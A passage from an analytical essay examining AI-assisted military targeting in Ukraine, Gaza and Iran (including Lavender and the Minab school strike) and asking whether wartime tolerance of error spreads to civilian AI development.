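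The software still operates mostly in the last several hundred metres of a drone's flight, as Litnarovych (2026) reports in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, but longer-range drones also use AI earlier in the flight. When jamming makes satellite navigation useless, a drone can work out where it is by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, as a Ukrainian ministry explained in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

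This kind of guidance has spread quickly. The newsletter Trench Art dates its large-scale use to 2025 for small quadcopters and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. One of these fixed-wing drones, the Hornet, can fly more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, most of them with AI guidance. According to Janes' reference guide, the Hornet's optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. A crew that let the drone choose its own target would be using an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, but it is unclear how often crews do this.

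Russia and Ukraine are both working on drones that need less human help. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The agency has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, but it had also recovered the hardware. A press report reproduced by The Lowdown Blog (2026) named the Ukrainian drone maker SkyFall as one of the companies quietly testing software that picks out people.

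Several estimates suggest that autonomous guidance in the last stretch of a drone's flight makes a large difference. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute reported in February 2025 that 60–80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones (small drones that a pilot flies through a camera) failed to reach their target. CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Breaking Defense (2025) reports a smaller gain, with guided drones three or four times as likely to hit. None of these estimates comes from a controlled trial, and the best units may have received the guidance modules first, which would exaggerate the effect. But even if 20–40% of unguided drones reach their target, as the institute's figures imply, a success rate of 70–80% would be about two to four times as high.

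Finding a target is much harder for the software than tracking one. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting catches less than half the targets because they are camouflaged. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* adds that AI-guided drones could not yet hit moving trucks. To protect civilians, Matviyuk leaves the final decision to strike to an operator, and every other Ukrainian company that spoke to Military Times said it did the same.

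Those companies have a commercial interest in sounding responsible, but their account fits the counter-argument that fighting forces prefer predictable tools. Ukraine has stronger reasons than almost any other country to do without human pilots, yet its drone makers have mostly limited automation to what software does well. They may automate the rest as soon as that works, so their restraint so far is weak evidence that it will last.

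New designs reach the front within weeks or months. The Ukrainian state checks drones before it buys them in bulk, but units also buy drones with donated money and try them immediately. Under a scheme that the state body Brave1 announced in July 2025, foreign companies can send a prototype, train Ukrainian soldiers online and wait for a report from the front. This allows the companies to leave much of the testing to soldiers in combat.

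Heavy use provides many trials. Ten thousand Hornets in three months is about 110 a day. At that rate, it would take about three days to run the 299 trials needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about a month to run the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. But the trials support such a claim only if somebody records every failure. Ukrainian units earn points for hits they confirm on video and can spend them on more drones, which gives them good reason to report destroying a gun but no reason to report hitting a farmhouse.

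Developers get some of this video. A Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of drone footage by December 2024, its founder told Reuters. Ukraine has since offered allies access to its combat data for training models, and Litnarovych reports that it has also offered Britain the targeting technology.

There is no public count of attacks by AI-guided drones on their own side. In the best-known case of a side having to destroy its own unmanned aircraft, a Russian fighter shot down an S-70 combat drone over eastern Ukraine in October 2024, apparently because the drone's operators had lost control of it. The S-70 was a prototype the size of a jet, and Russia had flown it over the front, where Ukraine recovered the wreck.

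Ukrainian developers and commanders accept failures that a peacetime army would spend years removing, though a module that sometimes loses its target is still better than a piloted drone that jamming would have brought down. Combat has raised the hit rate above that of the earlier drones, but it is unknown whether it has reduced strikes on the wrong people, and much of the fighting takes place where few civilians remain. Human pilots do not guarantee that civilians are spared either. A UN commission found in 2025 that Russian operators had deliberately hunted civilians with drones in the Kherson region.

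### Gaza

Israel's bombing of Gaza provides more direct evidence that commanders accepted a known rate of error from a machine, although most of this evidence comes from anonymous officers. For *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about the software of that name. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

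The officers said the army used Lavender only as an aid until about two weeks into the war. Staff then checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. After that, officers could adopt its lists without examining the evidence on each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

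An error rate of 10% on a list of 37,000 means about 3,700 people were wrongly marked as militants. This figure does not measure deaths, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list, and a strike could also kill the target's family and neighbours. The figure also depends on who counts as a militant. One officer said the people who trained the system used the term loosely and included civil defence workers.

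At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 26 working days, while at an hour each, a team of 50 would need more than four months. An army that wanted to strike thousands of people within weeks could not have given each case an hour without many more analysts, which fits Kempkey and colleagues' argument about scarcity. But the shortage of analysts depended on how many people commanders had decided to strike.

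The officers described a change in how the software's output was treated, from one clue among several to something close to an order, but no sudden change in the software itself. Commanders could also lengthen the list by lowering the score at which a person counted as a target, which added weaker cases without changing the code.

Other rules changed at the same time. Abraham's sources said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, when it had previously permitted none in such attacks. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike. In earlier wars in Gaza the limit had often been zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more. The newspaper also found that officers often estimated the number of civilians in a building from phone use across the neighbourhood instead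 of watching the building. The army tightened some rules from November 2023, but not to their pre-war level.

Under these rules, strikes would have killed many civilians even if Lavender had never made a mistake. With a limit of 20, officers could approve the deaths of 20 bystanders when the software had identified the target correctly. That makes it very hard to say how many deaths the software itself caused.

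The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, which analysts must examine independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find unknown members of a militant group from known ones. He added that people make the decisions. The conflicting accounts of how much checking took place could both be honest, because the military describes its official rules and the officers describe what they remember doing. The New York Times reported that the military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said it had followed the law.

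Later reporting gives an example of an error that careful review can catch. In an Associated Press investigation published in February 2025, an Israeli officer described a spreadsheet titled "finals" that was attached to several people's profiles as evidence against them. It listed at least 1,000 pupils taking an exam. He noticed the mistake because he opened the file, which a 20-second review would not leave time to do.

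In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May, when the Gaza health ministry had counted some 53,000 deaths. Named fighters would then be about 17% of the dead. The military disputed the figures, and the database may leave out fighters it could not name. Even so, the proportion is so low that choosing the right targets cannot have been enough to protect civilians. It does not separate the effect of Lavender from the effects of the bombs or the rules for strikes.

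The evidence therefore points mainly to commanders, who accepted more error than in earlier Gaza wars and knew roughly how much. Beyond the complaint about Lavender's training, there is little evidence on whether its developers also accepted more error. There is also no public evidence that use in combat made Lavender more accurate. The New York Times found that the army often did not review civilian harm after a strike, and without such reviews nobody could tell the developers which selections had been wrong.

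### Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what is known about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relied on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Newspapers in many countries repeated its findings, but those reports are not independent confirmation.

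The American armed forces have used AI to choose targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to US officials, the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help select weapons. Two years earlier, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven's algorithms helped find targets for a night of strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, calls this the first such American statement about particular strikes.

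The role of language models is less certain. Military Times reported that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Defense One (2026) warned against treating Claude as the whole system when it was one component. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said it was unclear in March exactly how the US had used Maven.

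American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to an opinion article in Rudaw, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has said that preparing a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, while one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. Two working weeks for a thousand targets is less than five minutes each. Sankar was promoting his product, but Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports a similar account from officials, who said Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes.

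The mistake at Minab predated the war. The school stood on land that had belonged to an Iranian naval compound, and the main American target database still listed it as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to that database. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, although the school had a website and satellite images showed its football pitch and brightly painted walls.

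Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to detect when its information was out of date or contradictory. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. If both accounts are true, officers showed the same automation bias as the Patriot crews who trusted their software, because they relied on Maven for a check that its maker did not think it was supposed to make.

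Reports disagree on whether Maven proposed the school as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes the claim that it did to Bloomberg. The Slovenian report *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* says that staff entered the site into Maven along with many others, and that Bloomberg did not find that AI had picked the school and ordered the attack. Both reports could be partly right if Maven ranked or recommended a site that people had entered.

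In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials blamed people for the strike. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, also thought the missiles had flown to the coordinates they were given. They are probably right about where the error began, but Maven allowed staff to process a thousand targets at a pace that left little time to find it. If one entry in a thousand is badly out of date, an army that strikes ten targets a day will hit a wrong one about every three months, while an army that strikes a thousand a day will hit about one every day.

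Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, Military Times reported. The software has probably improved since. The 60% figure often appears in accounts of Minab but has little to do with it, because it measures how well Maven recognised objects in images. At Minab, the image analyst had seen the change, and the failure was in the records.

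In 2022 the Pentagon had set itself a stricter standard by creating a programme to reduce civilian harm, with about 200 staff, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* The staff mapped where civilians were and suggested ways to attack that were less dangerous to them. ProPublica reports that the programme was dismantled after Hegseth made "lethality" a priority, and that one of its senior advisers was forced out in the spring of 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and only a handful of posts were restored for the war. No one from these teams reviewed the school before the attack. Officers can also ask for a separate check of the intelligence behind a target, but this is optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

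Spending an hour on each of the first thousand targets would have taken 25 people one week. There was time for this, because the site had been in the database for years and the United States chose the date of the attack. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that people make the final decision on what to attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Hegseth as saying in March that the United States never targets civilians. Both statements are consistent with the officials' account, because a person can approve a target in good faith based on a false record. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*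 reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on the same day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, were indiscriminate attacks and therefore war crimes.

Use in combat led Palantir to improve Maven. The company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with them said they had already found some. Other developers and the public have learned much less. Officials said in September that the Pentagon's inquiry had been almost complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections, though the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. No release had been reported by early December. Both chambers' draft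 defence bills would require disclosure, at least to Congress.

American political leaders and commanders thus accepted a higher risk of error than the Pentagon's own 2022 programme allowed. This is harder to blame on the war, because Hegseth's department cut the civilian-protection teams about a year before the fighting began, and the time pressure came from an order for an overwhelming first assault, which the United States could have postponed.

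The evidence from these wars fits poorly with the assumption that fear of losing makes people careless. Ukraine faces by far the greatest danger of the countries using these tools, yet its drone makers say they keep an operator in charge of the final strike. The United States had little reason to fear defeat by Iran, and its forces made the best-documented mistake, at Minab. The comparison is rough, because a drone pilot looks at the target while a planner looks at a database, and far more reporters have investigated Minab than any single Ukrainian strike. But confidence of winning may loosen standards at least as much as fear does, since the side that expects to win also expects to suffer little from its errors.

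The other assumption, that safety requires a sacrifice, fits Gaza better than Iran. Properly checking 37,000 people in Gaza would have made the campaign much slower. In the Iran case, correcting one database entry in 2019 would have taken a few minutes and kept the US from wasting two missiles and getting into a great deal of diplomatic trouble.

### From the battlefield to civilian AI

If wartime habits stay within armies, they endanger people in war zones but do not affect the development of ordinary AI models. They might spread beyond armies by several routes, but the evidence that these routes exist is much stronger than the evidence that carelessness spreads through them.

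People and companies already move between military and commercial AI work. Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Hornet, is backed by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In July 2026, while Ukraine was firing thousands of Hornets, the company's drone also flew at a US Marine exercise in California. Executives from Meta and OpenAI hold part-time commissions in the US Army. In May, the Pentagon opened its classified networks to seven technology companies, and AP noted that some of them, including the chip maker Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, were new to such work. An engineer who has watched soldiers improve an unfinished product may be more willing to release the next one unfinished, but seeing such a product fail may equally make her more cautious.

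Battlefield data is a less likely way for tolerance of error to spread to other AI development. Millions of hours of video of trenches and tanks would help someone build a better drone but would add little to a chatbot. Software that navigates by landmarks could make civilian drones safer when satellite signals fail. Software that learns to pick out people from the air could pass from armies to police forces, which would spread a surveillance capability but would not in itself make developers less careful.

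War's influence on AI companies is hardest to trace through norms, partly because the military also takes norms from software companies. Those companies were releasing products early and fixing faults later long before Hegseth adopted the idea in his strategy, so a war isn't needed to explain why an AI company now releases a model after a short test.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's CSET told AP that the armed forces find it hard to roll out tools fast enough to matter while training people not to trust them too much. Hospitals and banks have the same problem with the same models. They could learn from a military that solved it, but would miss useful warnings if it hid its failures. Palantir, for example, sells software to civilian customers who also depend on old records. They would benefit from knowing what its product failed to catch at Minab and whether anyone had told the officers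 not to rely on it.

Some civilian companies have also held to their own limits during a war. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped supplying some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Anthropic kept its two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude as the war with Iran began. OpenAI, which had taken the Pentagon's business, paused training in August and September 2026 over the behaviour of its own agents, while the war continued.

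Standards could still be slowly declining despite these examples, and nobody is measuring whether they are. To detect a decline, researchers would need to compare how long companies tested their models and how many people worked on safety before and after they took on military work, then compare those changes with changes at companies that did no military work. No such comparison has been published. Most of the leading American developers now hold defence contracts, so few companies are left to serve as a comparison group.
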